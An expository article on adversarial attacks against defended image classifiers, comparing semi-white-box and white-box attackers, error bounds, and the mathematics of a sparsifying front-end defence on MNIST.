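# Semi-White-Box and White-Box Attacks: What Each Test Reveals About a Defended Classifier

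## Adversarial examples, defences and error under attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The usual examples are images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, then a leading image classifier, classified the result differently.

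Researchers have since proposed many defences, but most failed soon after publication. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) attribute much of this failure to the way their inventors tested them. Such tests differ in how much the attacker knows. A semi-white-box attacker has full knowledge of the classifier but none of the defence, while a white-box attacker has full knowledge of both. Comparing the two attacks first requires some definitions and a little algebra to establish what any attack's result reveals about a classifier.

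A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of N numbers, and computes a score for each class. Its decision is the class with the highest score. This may differ from the true label, which is the class the input belongs to. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits used throughout this literature, each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so N = 784, and each number is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 to 1.

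The attacker adds a perturbation e, a list of N changes, one for each pixel. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any one input value, so ‖e‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm ‖e‖∞ is the size of the largest entry of e. With ε = 0.1, a pixel of brightness 0.5 may end up anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The budget doesn't limit the total change, so all 784 pixels may change by 0.1 at once. The image then looks a little grainier, but an image of a 3 still shows a 3. The budget has to be small so that the true label stays the same; otherwise a changed decision would not be an error. Carlini and colleagues concede that this rule is artificial and fits real threats imperfectly, but they consider it exact enough for principled work and think a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

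Some defences change how the classifier learns. Others add a front end, a processing step such as JPEG compression that is meant to weaken the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. In *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) describe a sequence in which the attacker adds a perturbation e to the clean image x, the front end f transforms the sum, and the classifier g computes its scores from f(x + e). The front end never receives the clean image for comparison.

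### Attackers, attacks and two kinds of error

An attacker here means someone with particular knowledge and a particular budget, and an attack is one procedure they might run. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) makes this distinction mathematically. It first fixes the set of perturbations the attacker may use, then treats each known attack as an algorithm, better or worse, for searching that set. The same attacker could run endless attacks, but most, such as adding random noise, work poorly.

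Error under attack is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets wrong after a given attack, and accuracy under attack is the rest. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard for these figures. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the classifier still gets right. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the budget is 8/255, or eight steps of an 8-bit colour scale. An ordinary network on the RobustBench list has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under AutoAttack. The best entry, a network trained on adversarial examples, has 73.71% under AutoAttack. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey from October, still gives the record as 74%, and cites a prediction that reaching the plateau of about 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with about 10²¹ used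 so far.

Worst-case error is the share of inputs for which some permitted perturbation results in misclassification, whether or not an attack finds it. If C(x) is the decision on input x and y is the true label, the input counts when C(x + e) ≠ y for at least one e with ‖e‖∞ ≤ ε. For a defended classifier, C is the front end and the classifier together. Since e = 0 is permitted, images that C misclassifies without any perturbation also count.

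Worst-case error depends only on the classifier and the perturbation budget, while error under attack also depends on the attack procedure and on what its designer knew, including whether the true labels were available.

### The best attack on a linear classifier

The two quantities can be made equal for a linear classifier with two classes. It computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each pixel, and b is a constant. It picks the positive class if the score is above zero and the negative class otherwise. The true label y is +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class.

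Adding e changes the score by w·e = Σ wᵢeᵢ, whatever the image. Pixel i contributes wᵢeᵢ to the change, and since eᵢ must lie between −ε and ε, that contribution can never exceed ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches this maximum at every pixel at once, because the budget applies to each pixel separately and spending it on one leaves the others untouched. The largest possible rise in the score is therefore

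ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + … + ε|w_N| = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The perturbation that achieves it is e = ε sgn(w), which means +ε wherever the weight is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. To cause an error the attacker must push against the true class, so the sign flips for positive images: e = −yε sgn(w).

An image is therefore vulnerable exactly when its margin y(w·x + b), the distance of its score from zero on the correct side, is smaller than ε‖w‖₁ (leaving ties aside). Counting these images gives the worst-case error of such a classifier, with no need to run an attack.

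Suppose that all 784 weights have absolute value 0.05 and that ε = 0.1. If the attacker changes every pixel in the direction that lowers the score, each pixel contributes 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the score falls by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. A positive image with a score of 2 then drops to −1.92. If the attacker instead chooses the sign of each change at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The score stays near 2, and a random change large enough to flip it would be about 14 standard deviations from the mean.

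The gap widens with image size because the aligned shift grows in proportion to N and the random one only to √N. At 56 × 56 pixels with the same weights, the shifts are 15.68 and 0.28. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples as the result of many changes, each too small to matter alone, that add up because they all push the output in the same direction. This also explains why a classifier that withstands random noise may still fail badly under attack.

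Gopalakrishnan and colleagues ran the attack on a linear support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) that separated 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.1 its accuracy fell from 98.64% to 0.25%. Since no perturbation within the budget can do more damage, 99.75% is the worst-case error. The formula doesn't account for the limits on brightness, which must stay between 0 and 1. If the attacked image must be valid, pixels already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, so ε‖w‖₁ becomes an upper bound that the attack may not reach.

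### Gradient attacks on neural networks

A neural network has a gradient at each point, but no single list of weights w determines its score everywhere. Let J(x, y) be the loss, which grows as the network's scores move away from the true label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss changes when that pixel alone changes slightly.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. It perturbs the image once, by e = ε sgn(∇ₓJ(x, y)). For a linear classifier trained with the usual logistic loss, the gradient is −y times a positive multiple of w, so FGSM reduces to the attack just derived and finds the worst perturbation exactly. For a network, it treats the loss as linear across the whole perturbation budget. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, it gave one of their networks an error of 89.4%.

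Researchers disagree about how well a straight slope approximates a network's behaviour near an input. Goodfellow and colleagues held that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues build on this view. In a network of ReLU units, which either pass their input on or output zero, the score is exactly linear until some unit switches, and they argue that a small perturbation switches few. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their FGSM counterparts lie in different linear regions, and that networks are less linear in the FGSM direction than in random ones. This is evidence against the linear explanation more than against FGSM, which clearly works on many networks. It is also a reason to recompute the gradient as the attack changes the image.

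Projected gradient descent (PGD) does so. It takes many small steps of size α, each along the sign of the gradient at the current point:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sgn(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))).

The projection Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget, repeats the run from several others, and keeps the most damaging result. FGSM is the one-step version. On an undefended four-layer network at ε = 0.2, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues measured 42.01% accuracy under FGSM and 5.12% under PGD with 100 restarts. The network and the attacker's knowledge and budget were the same in both tests, and a tester who used only FGSM would have missed more than a third of the errors that PGD found.

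Mądry and colleagues suspected that attackers who rely on gradients can do little better than PGD. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They acknowledged that gradient-based attacks might miss isolated points with higher loss.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

If an attack makes a classifier misclassify 150 of 1,000 test images, the classifier's worst-case error on that test set is at least 15%. The other 850 images may still be vulnerable to perturbations that the attack failed to find. Error under attack is therefore a lower bound on worst-case error, however crude the attack. Testers can raise this bound by running several attacks and counting an image as an error if any of them succeeds.

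The lower bound on a model's worst-case error can rise without any change to the model, as happened with one RobustBench entry. Its developers added an operator called MeanSparse to a trained network, and the resulting model ranked first with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. A further attack, which substituted an approximate gradient in the backward pass, reduced the accuracy to 73.10%, raising the bound from 24.72% to 26.90%.

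An upper bound on worst-case error requires a certificate, a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the classifier's decision on a given input. An input that is both certified and correctly classified cannot add to the worst-case error, so the upper bound is 100% minus the share of such inputs. Many papers report accuracy instead, for which certificates give a lower bound and attacks give an upper bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the proportion of inputs for which a verifier proves robustness, and accuracy under AutoAttack can never be lower than that.

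In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) extended the linear formula to networks. An attack can shift a linear classifier's score by at most ε‖w‖₁. A network's slope varies with the input, so they bounded the shift using the steepest slope anywhere within the budget. That slope is too hard to compute, so they replaced it with a larger number that an optimiser can find. For a small network trained for this purpose, they proved that no attack with ε = 0.1 could cause more than 35% error on MNIST. PGD caused 15%. Another certification method gave an upper bound of 99% for the same network, which is valid but almost uninformative, so a poor upper bound may reflect the method of proof more than the network.

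The exact value is sometimes within reach. In general the computation is NP-hard, meaning that nobody has an algorithm for it that stays fast as networks grow. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each ReLU unit that might switch an on/off variable and let a solver search the combinations. Given enough time, the solver returns either an adversarial example or a certificate for every image. For four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained to resist a different budget, they settled every test image:

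| Budget ε | Error on clean images | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Earlier upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

The error PGD finds is close to the true adversarial error at the smallest budget, but nearly ten percentage points too low at the largest, even though these networks have no front end to hinder the attack. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one lay close to the limit of the budget.

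For larger networks, we can rarely compute the worst-case error exactly. Attacks give a lower bound on it and proofs give an upper bound, and the two can still be close. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network with 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% proved accuracy, so its worst-case error is between 67.36% and 67.76%. The same network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

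## What the attacker is assumed to know

To compute the best attack on a linear classifier, e = −yε sgn(w), the attacker needs the classifier's weights w and the true label y. If the classifier has a front end, the attacker also needs to know how it works, because it alters the perturbation and an attack based on w alone may no longer be the best one.

An attacker may therefore know the classifier's internals (its architecture and weights), the defence, the true labels of the inputs they attack, or any combination of these. For example, someone might download a classifier's weights from a public repository without learning that a company runs it behind a JPEG compression step, while someone else might have the company's complete source code but only unlabelled images to attack. Names such as "white-box" usually indicate whether the attacker knows the internals, and sometimes whether they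 know the defence, but not whether they know the labels.

### Two attackers who differ on one answer

*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) places a front end before a linear classifier that keeps only the few largest coefficients of each image. The semi-white-box attacker designs the perturbation from the classifier's weights w alone, as if there were no front end. The white-box attacker also knows w, but chooses the perturbation that shifts the score most after passing through the front end.

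The semi-white-box and white-box attackers have the same knowledge of the true labels. When Marzi and colleagues attacked a classifier that separates two digits, they used the true labels to choose the sign of the perturbation for each image. They remark that an attacker in practice usually has the classifier's decisions instead, but this limitation is unrelated to whether the attacker knows the front end. For neural networks, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations*, assumed in both attacks that the attacker knows the label. They call this assumption pessimistic but realistic, since the attacker can first run the image through an accurate network. However, that gives the attacker another classifier's decision, which will be wrong on some images.

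In their longer paper on sparsifying front ends, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues say the same two scenarios depend on the attacker's "knowledge of the defense and the classifier". This is slightly misleading, because the attacker has the classifier's weights in both.

The second question has a clear meaning only when the defence is a separate component. In adversarial training, the defender trains the network on attacked images, so the weights contain the whole defence and the semi-white-box and white-box attackers are the same. A worked example in *SoK*, a survey of what attackers know by Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), illustrates this by accident. It describes a PGD attacker against an adversarially trained network. A table gives this attacker no information about the defence, while the text gives it full awareness. The pseudocode collects the information about the defence but never uses it.

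Retraining also makes the first two questions harder to separate. *A Computationally Efficient Method for Defending Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks* (Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal, 2019) defines the semi-white-box attacker much as Marzi and colleagues do. Its defence compresses the 784 pixels of an MNIST image to 47 numbers and trains a new classifier on those numbers. The attacker, however, computes gradients on the original classifier, which no longer makes the decisions, so this is a transfer attack, computed on one model and applied to another. In the formulas of Marzi and colleagues, the same w appears in the attack and in the classifier behind the front end, so their attacker knows the weights in use and is better informed than the one Sahay and colleagues tested under the same name.

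### The attacker who can only send queries

An attacker with the weights can compute gradients on their own machine. A query-only attacker doesn't know the model's internals and can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be the scores for all classes or only the predicted class.

An attacker who sees only the classifier's decisions can still attack it. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) describes decision-based attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly tries smaller perturbations, queries the classifier with each one, and rejects those that no longer fool it. Over many queries, the altered image moves closer to the original.

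Such attacks can be very effective. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compiled results for undefended classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One attack that used only the classifiers' decisions caused an average error of 99.49%, and one that used only their scores caused 98.5%. The first attack limited the overall size of the perturbation, and the second limited the number of changed pixels. Neither limited the largest change to any pixel, so we can't compare these figures directly with errors under PGD.

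The phrase "sees only the classifier's decisions" can describe two different attackers. The practical attacker whom Marzi and colleagues mention lacks the true labels but has the weights w. This attacker needs one decision per image, to use in place of the true label, and computes the perturbation from the weights. The query-only attacker has no weights and needs decisions on many altered versions of the same image to find where the classifier's decision changes.

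### One name for several attackers

Other authors use different names for the attacker who knows the classifier but not the defence. Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, call this attacker grey-box. Machado and colleagues also use this term and credit the idea to Meng and Chen, who proposed the MagNet defence. Some authors say "oblivious". Sahay and colleagues use "defence-blind" for both their semi-white-box attacker and one who knows neither the classifier nor the defence.

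The term "semi-white-box" also has a second, unrelated meaning. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced AdvGAN, which trains a neural network, the generator, to output a perturbation for any input image. Training requires the target classifier, because its loss is used to measure whether the perturbations work. They called this setting "semi-whitebox" because the trained generator needs only the image, not the classifier. It produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation-based attack. *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* (2019) uses the term for a similar generator, and Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, use it for attacks by trained networks with limited access to the model.

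Under the two meanings, the same attacker can fall into different classes. Suppose an attacker trains a generator against a classifier and its front end together, then loses access to both. Xiao and colleagues would call this a semi-white-box attack, while Marzi and colleagues would call it white-box because the attacker used the defence to design it. The survey by Machado and colleagues has the same problem. It defines a grey-box attacker as one who doesn't know the defence, but it lists AdvGAN as grey-box even though Xiao and colleagues define AdvGAN's setting by when the attacker has access.

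*Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2020) added the translucent-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the defence mechanism, the training algorithm and the distribution of the training data, but not the final parameters. Such an attacker can train surrogate models by the same process and attack those. Ge and colleagues also found researchers using "black-box" for attackers who can only query the model, for attackers with surrogates, and for attackers who ignore the defence.

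*Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tries to standardise the vocabulary. It defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture and hyperparameters. The definition includes adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs for the particular defence in place. Grey-box covers everything between white-box and black-box, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, or one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. None of these examples is an attacker who knows the classifier but not the defence, and the passage on attacker knowledge doesn't use the term "semi-white-box".

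On a literal reading, even the white-box attacker of Marzi and colleagues could be grey-box for NIST, because the definition of that attacker mentions only the weights and the front end, not the training data. Knowing the training data would not help this attacker, since the best perturbation against a linear classifier can be computed from the weights, the front end and the image.

| Name | Knows the classifier's internals? | Knows the defence? | Used this way by |
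|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Yes | Marzi and colleagues; Vacanti and Van Looveren; Ge and colleagues |
| White-box | Yes, and the training data | Yes | NIST |
| Semi-white-box | Yes | No | Marzi and colleagues |
| Semi-white-box | Yes, for the classifier as it was before the defence | No | Sahay and colleagues |
| Semi-white-box | Only while the generator trains | Not specified | Xiao and colleagues; *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* |
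| Grey-box | Yes | No | Vacanti and Van Looveren; Machado and colleagues |
| Grey-box | In part | Not specified | NIST |
| Oblivious | Yes | No | Various authors |
| Translucent-box | Architecture and training process, but not the parameters | Yes, the mechanism | Ge and colleagues |
| Black-box | No, queries only | No | Vacanti and Van Looveren |
| Black-box | No, trains a substitute | No | Sahay and colleagues |

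The table has no column for true labels because names such as "white-box" don't indicate whether the attacker knows them. Authors tend to settle that question without comment when they define success. Vacanti and Van Looveren count an attack as successful if it changes the classifier's decision, which an attacker can check without knowing the correct class. Ge and colleagues require the classifier to be right about the original image and wrong about the altered one, so their definition depends on the true label. The two definitions agree on every image that the classifier originally gets right.

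### Ranking attackers by what they know

Fenaux and Kerschbaum replace the names with a formal comparison. They model each piece of knowledge as an oracle, an imaginary service that gives the attacker a fixed kind of information when consulted. One oracle returns the classifier's parameters. Another returns the scores for a submitted image, and another returns only the decision; both count the queries left. The oracles fall into four categories, covering the model, the data, the training and the defence.

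The attacker's knowledge of the defence has three levels. If the front end is JPEG compression, for example, a fully aware attacker knows this and the quality setting. A partly aware attacker knows that it is JPEG compression but has only a list of possible settings. The third attacker has a list of possible defences that includes JPEG compression.

One oracle dominates another if a single efficient algorithm can compute the second oracle's output from the first's for every input. A classifier's parameters therefore dominate its scores, because the attacker can run the classifier, and the scores dominate the decision, because the attacker can pick the highest score. When oracles return lists of candidates, a shorter list dominates a longer one that contains it.

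In this definition, the algorithm f must be a general method that works for any secret. For any particular set of weights, there is a trivial program that prints them. If f could be that program, an oracle that returns nothing useful would dominate the one that returns the weights.

The ranking is a partial order, so some pairs of oracles can't be ranked against each other. For such a pair, Fenaux and Kerschbaum define a combined oracle that returns both outputs and ranks above either one alone.

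The semi-white-box attacker and the query-only attacker can form such a pair. If the queries go to the bare classifier, the semi-white-box attacker can compute every answer from the weights and ranks higher. But in a deployed system, the queries pass through the front end. The semi-white-box attacker can't predict those answers without knowing the front end, and the query-only attacker can't recover the weights from a limited number of answers, so neither ranks above the other. Vacanti and Van Looveren are right that security against white-box attackers implies security against grey-box and black-box ones, but this doesn't determine whether grey-box or black-box attackers are more dangerous.

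An attacker who knows everything a second attacker knows can run any attack the second can, so the first attacker's best attack does at least as much damage. But a particular attack that uses more knowledge can do less damage than one that uses less. Sahay and colleagues took MNIST images that a classifier had labelled correctly and measured the percentage it still labelled correctly after an FGSM attack, averaged over budgets from 0.01 to 0.50. Without the defence, 15.95% were still correct after their semi-white-box attack and 19.16% after an attack computed on a substitute network. With the defence, the figures were 97.14% and 75.86%, so the substitute attack did much more damage despite using less knowledge of the target. They attribute this to their training method, which taught the defence to remove noise that followed the original classifier's gradient. They add that an attacker with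 access to the target could still choose the substitute attack.

The formal order also does not rank some pairs of attackers that are easy to rank in practice. Ge and colleagues note that a white-box attacker may not know the distribution of the training data, but a translucent-box attacker does. They argue that the white-box attacker is still strictly more powerful for finding adversarial examples. The survey by Fenaux and Kerschbaum supports this for undefended classifiers. On ImageNet, white-box attacks caused error rates of about 96% to 100%, while the best attack using surrogates, which had access to the training data and training function, caused 93.48%. The attacks used different budgets and networks, so the gap is only a rough measure.

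The survey covers the second of the three questions in much less detail. None of the 83 recent papers that Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered gave the attacker any information about a defence.

### The defence without the labels, or the labels without the defence

Attackers who have the classifier's weights can differ in what else they know. One may know the defence but not the true labels, while another, like the semi-white-box attacker of Marzi and colleagues, knows the true labels but not the defence.

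Fenaux and Kerschbaum's four categories do not include true labels. In a grounded attack, their term for an attack that starts from a genuine image, an input oracle gives the attacker both the image and its true label. Their framework therefore has no grounded attacker who lacks the labels. To include one, we can add an input oracle that returns only the image and apply their rules unchanged.

The first attacker can estimate the labels by running each clean image through the defended classifier and using its decisions. But the rule requires the right answer for every input, and a classifier with 98% accuracy mislabels 20 images in 1,000. The first attacker's knowledge would dominate only if the classifier made no errors on clean images.

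The second attacker cannot work out the defence from what it has. The labels describe only the images, and the same weights could be used with many different front ends, so neither attacker can be ranked above the other.

The partial order treats the two gaps in the attackers' knowledge alike, though they differ in size. The first attacker has wrong information about 2% of the images and could often correct it by looking at them, since anyone can read a handwritten digit. The second attacker lacks information that may matter for every image. That information is almost useless if the front end barely changes the perturbation, but it may be decisive if the front end removes most of the perturbation.

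Neither attacker can do everything the other can, so the error one causes is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the error the other could cause. To cover both with one attacker, a tester has to give it the defence and the true labels. The white-box attacker of Marzi and colleagues has both.

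## One defence under both attacks: the sparsifying front end

Marzi and colleagues tested a sparsifying front end under both attacks. Like JPEG compression, it works because a few well-chosen numbers can describe most of an image. It rewrites the image as a list of such numbers, keeps the largest few and discards the rest. An attacker who changes every pixel slightly also changes every number in the list slightly, but most of these changes disappear with the discarded numbers.

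### From image to score

The front end needs an orthonormal basis, which is a set of N basis functions ψ₁, …, ψ_N. Each basis function is a list of N entries, like an image. Each has length 1, so ψₖ·ψₖ = 1, and any two different ones satisfy ψⱼ·ψₖ = 0. The coefficient of an image x on ψₖ is cₖ = ψₖ·x, and the sum of all the cₖψₖ is exactly x. The front end then works in four steps:

1. Compute the N coefficients of the input.
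2. Keep the K coefficients with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero.
3. Rebuild an image x̂ by adding up cₖψₖ over the K coefficients that remain.
4. Pass x̂ to the classifier, which computes the score w·x̂ + b.

The support S_K(x) is the set of K positions kept in step 2, and the sparsity level is ρ = K/N. Every step is linear except the second, which is nonlinear because the support depends on the image. For example, the front end may keep different coefficients for a 3 than for a 7.

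Four pixels are enough to see the whole mechanism. The Haar basis, the simplest wavelet basis, consists in this case of

ψ₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1)
ψ₂ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1)
ψ₃ = (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2
ψ₄ = (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2.

The coefficient on ψ₁ measures overall brightness, and the other three measure contrasts between pixels. Let the image be x = ψ₁ + 0.9ψ₃, which is about (1.14, −0.14, 0.5, 0.5), ignoring the limits on brightness. Its coefficients are 1, 0, 0.9 and 0. With K = 1, the front end keeps only the coefficient on ψ₁, so the support is {1} and the rebuilt image is ψ₁ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

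Suppose the classifier has weights w = (3, −1, 2, 2) and b = 0. The front end lowers the score of the unattacked image x from 5.55 to 3 because it discards a contrast that the classifier was using. Marzi and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier on images that have already passed through the front end, so that its weights suit these inputs.

The theory avoids the problem by assuming that every image is exactly K-sparse, meaning that at most K of its coefficients are nonzero. The front end returns such an image unchanged.

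### The score shift under each attack

Suppose that the attacker adds e and the support stays the same. Each surviving coefficient changes from cₖ to cₖ + ψₖ·e, so the rebuilt image changes by

P_K(e, x) = Σ (ψₖ·e)ψₖ, summed over the k in S_K(x).

P_K(e, x) is the projection of the perturbation e onto the basis functions that the front end keeps for x. The score changes by w·P_K(e, x) = Σ (ψₖ·w)(ψₖ·e). This sum is symmetric in w and e, so the change also equals e·P_K(w, x), where P_K(w, x) is the projection of the weights w onto the same basis functions.

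The second form turns the defended classifier into a problem already solved. For this image, the front end and classifier together respond to a perturbation just as an undefended linear classifier with weights P_K(w, x) would. These effective weights give the largest possible score shift in each case:

- With no front end, the best perturbation is ε sgn(w), and the shift is ε‖w‖₁.
- The semi-white-box attacker still uses ε sgn(w), and the shift is ε|sgn(w)·P_K(w, x)|.
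- The white-box attacker knows the effective weights and uses ε sgn(P_K(w, x)). The shift is ε‖P_K(w, x)‖₁.

As before, the attacker flips the sign of the perturbation to suit the true label.

In the four-pixel example, w·ψ₁ = 3, so the effective weights are 3ψ₁ = (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). With ε = 0.04 the shifts are:

| Attack | Perturbation, as a multiple of ε | Score shift | Shift at ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
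| No front end | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 8ε | 0.32 |
| Semi-white-box | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 3ε | 0.12 |
| White-box | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 6ε | 0.24 |

The attacks differ only at the second pixel. The semi-white-box attacker darkens it, because its weight in w is −1, and brightens the other three. The white-box attacker brightens all four, because only the average brightness gets through the front end and darkening one pixel would cancel the effect of brightening another.

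If the support stays the same, the white-box shift is at least as large as the semi-white-box one, because ε sgn(P_K(w, x)) is the best perturbation against the effective weights. The two shifts are equal when w and P_K(w, x) have the same sign at every pixel. With K = 2, for example, the front end also keeps the coefficient on ψ₃, and the effective weights become (3.5, −0.5, 1.5, 1.5). Their signs match those of w, so both attacks shift the score by 7ε and knowing the defence doesn't help the attacker.

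The semi-white-box formula takes an absolute value, so it doesn't show that the attack can help the classifier. If the weights were (5, −1, −1, −1), the example image would score 1 after the front end with K = 1. An attacker trying to lower that score would darken the first pixel and brighten the other three. This would raise the average brightness, and the score would go up by ε.

A smaller shift also doesn't guarantee a more robust classifier. Robustness depends on the margin relative to the ℓ₁ norm of the weights, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as a normalised margin. In the example, the attack on the undefended classifier causes a shift of 0.32, about 6% of the margin of 5.55. The white-box attack on the defended classifier causes a shift of 0.24, which is 8% of the margin of 3. The percentage is higher because the front end reduced the shift by a quarter but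 the margin by almost half.

For some weights, the front end even increases the shift. Suppose w = (1, 0, 0, 0) and K = 2, so the classifier uses only the first pixel and the front end returns the clean image unchanged. The effective weights are then (0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25). An attacker could shift the undefended score by ε, but a white-box attacker can shift the defended score by 1.5ε because the rebuilt first pixel depends on all four input pixels. Any general claim that the front end weakens attacks therefore needs an assumption about the weights.

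### When the support stays the same

All these formulas depend on the high-SNR condition, S_K(x + e) = S_K(x). (SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio, with the perturbation as the noise.) Proposition 1 of Marzi and colleagues gives a simple test for it. Let λ be the absolute value of the smallest coefficient that the front end keeps, and let M be the largest ℓ₁ norm of any basis function. If x is exactly K-sparse and

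λ/ε > 2M,

then no perturbation within the budget changes the support.

The proof reuses the bound on a linear score, since each coefficient is a linear score with weights ψₖ. The attacker can therefore move a coefficient by at most ε‖ψₖ‖₁, which is no more than εM. A coefficient that the front end keeps stays above λ − εM in absolute value, and one that started at zero stays at or below εM. When λ is greater than 2εM, the two ranges don't overlap.

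The condition is easier to meet when the basis functions are localised. A function of length 1 spread evenly over m pixels has entries of size 1/√m, so its ℓ₁ norm is √m. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the largest norm M can range from 1, for single pixels, to 28, for a basis that includes a function covering the whole image evenly. At ε = 0.1, the smallest kept coefficient must exceed 0.4 if M is 2, as when each function covers four pixels evenly, and 5.6 if M is 28. Marzi and colleagues therefore expect wavelets, which are mostly small patches, to work better than the discrete cosine transform, whose functions are waves that extend across the image.

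The four-pixel image shows why the assumption of exact sparsity matters. It isn't exactly 1-sparse, because the front end discards a coefficient of 0.9. With λ = 1, M = 2 and ε = 0.05, the ratio λ/ε is 20, far above the required 4. Yet the perturbation 0.05 × (1, −1, −1, −1) lowers the first coefficient to 0.95 and raises the third to 0.97, so the front end wrongly keeps the third instead of the first.

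For images that are only approximately sparse, the same proof works if λ is replaced by the gap between the smallest kept coefficient and the largest discarded one. The gap in the example is 0.1, which guarantees that the support stays the same for budgets below 0.025. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the support also stays the same for every permitted perturbation at ε = 0.04. The attacker closes the gap fastest by pushing along ψ₃ − ψ₁, whose ℓ₁ norm is 2.414. This closes only 0.097 of the 0.1, so the three shifts in the table are exact.

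A later paper, *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020), studies a related defence whose classifier finds its sparse representation by solving an optimisation problem. The paper's proofs also rely on a gap, called the encoder gap, to show that the representation stays sparse when an attacker adds a perturbation of limited total energy.

Real digits are not exactly sparse, and neighbours in a sorted list of 784 coefficients usually lie close together, so the strict guarantee will seldom apply to a whole MNIST image. Marzi and colleagues claim only that the condition holds approximately when the front end keeps 1–5% of the coefficients. In the appendix to their longer paper, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that the support stayed mostly intact under attack for most images. The overlap between the supports before and after the attack had almost the same distribution for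 images on which the defence failed as for those on which it succeeded, so a changed support doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the errors. At larger ρ or ε the support changes more, and the white-box formula then targets the wrong coefficients.

### How much the front end weakens each attack

Since some weights defeat the front end, Marzi and colleagues prove their results for random weights. They assume that the support stays the same and that the N weights are independent draws from one distribution with mean and median zero. The average absolute weight is μ, and the average squared weight is σ².

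Without a front end, the shift ε‖w‖₁ is then close to εμN.

Theorem 1 covers the semi-white-box attack. As K grows, the shift divided by K converges to εμ, so the shift is close to εμK and the front end reduces it by a factor of K/N. (The factor ε is missing from the original statement, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues restore it in the longer paper.)

In the proof, each kept basis function ψₖ contributes ε(ψₖ·sgn(w))(ψₖ·w) to the shift. Expanding this product gives one term for every pair of pixels. Terms with two different pixels average zero, because the sign of one weight is independent of the other weight. A term that pairs a pixel with itself averages μ times the square of ψₖ's entry at that pixel, and these squares add up to 1. Each kept function therefore contributes εμ on average, whatever its shape. The variance of the total grows no faster than K, so the shift per kept coefficient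 approaches εμ as K increases.

On MNIST, the shift can still vary considerably between classifiers, because keeping 2% of the 784 coefficients leaves only about 16. For normally distributed weights, the variance bound in the proof allows a standard deviation of up to 40% of the mean shift.

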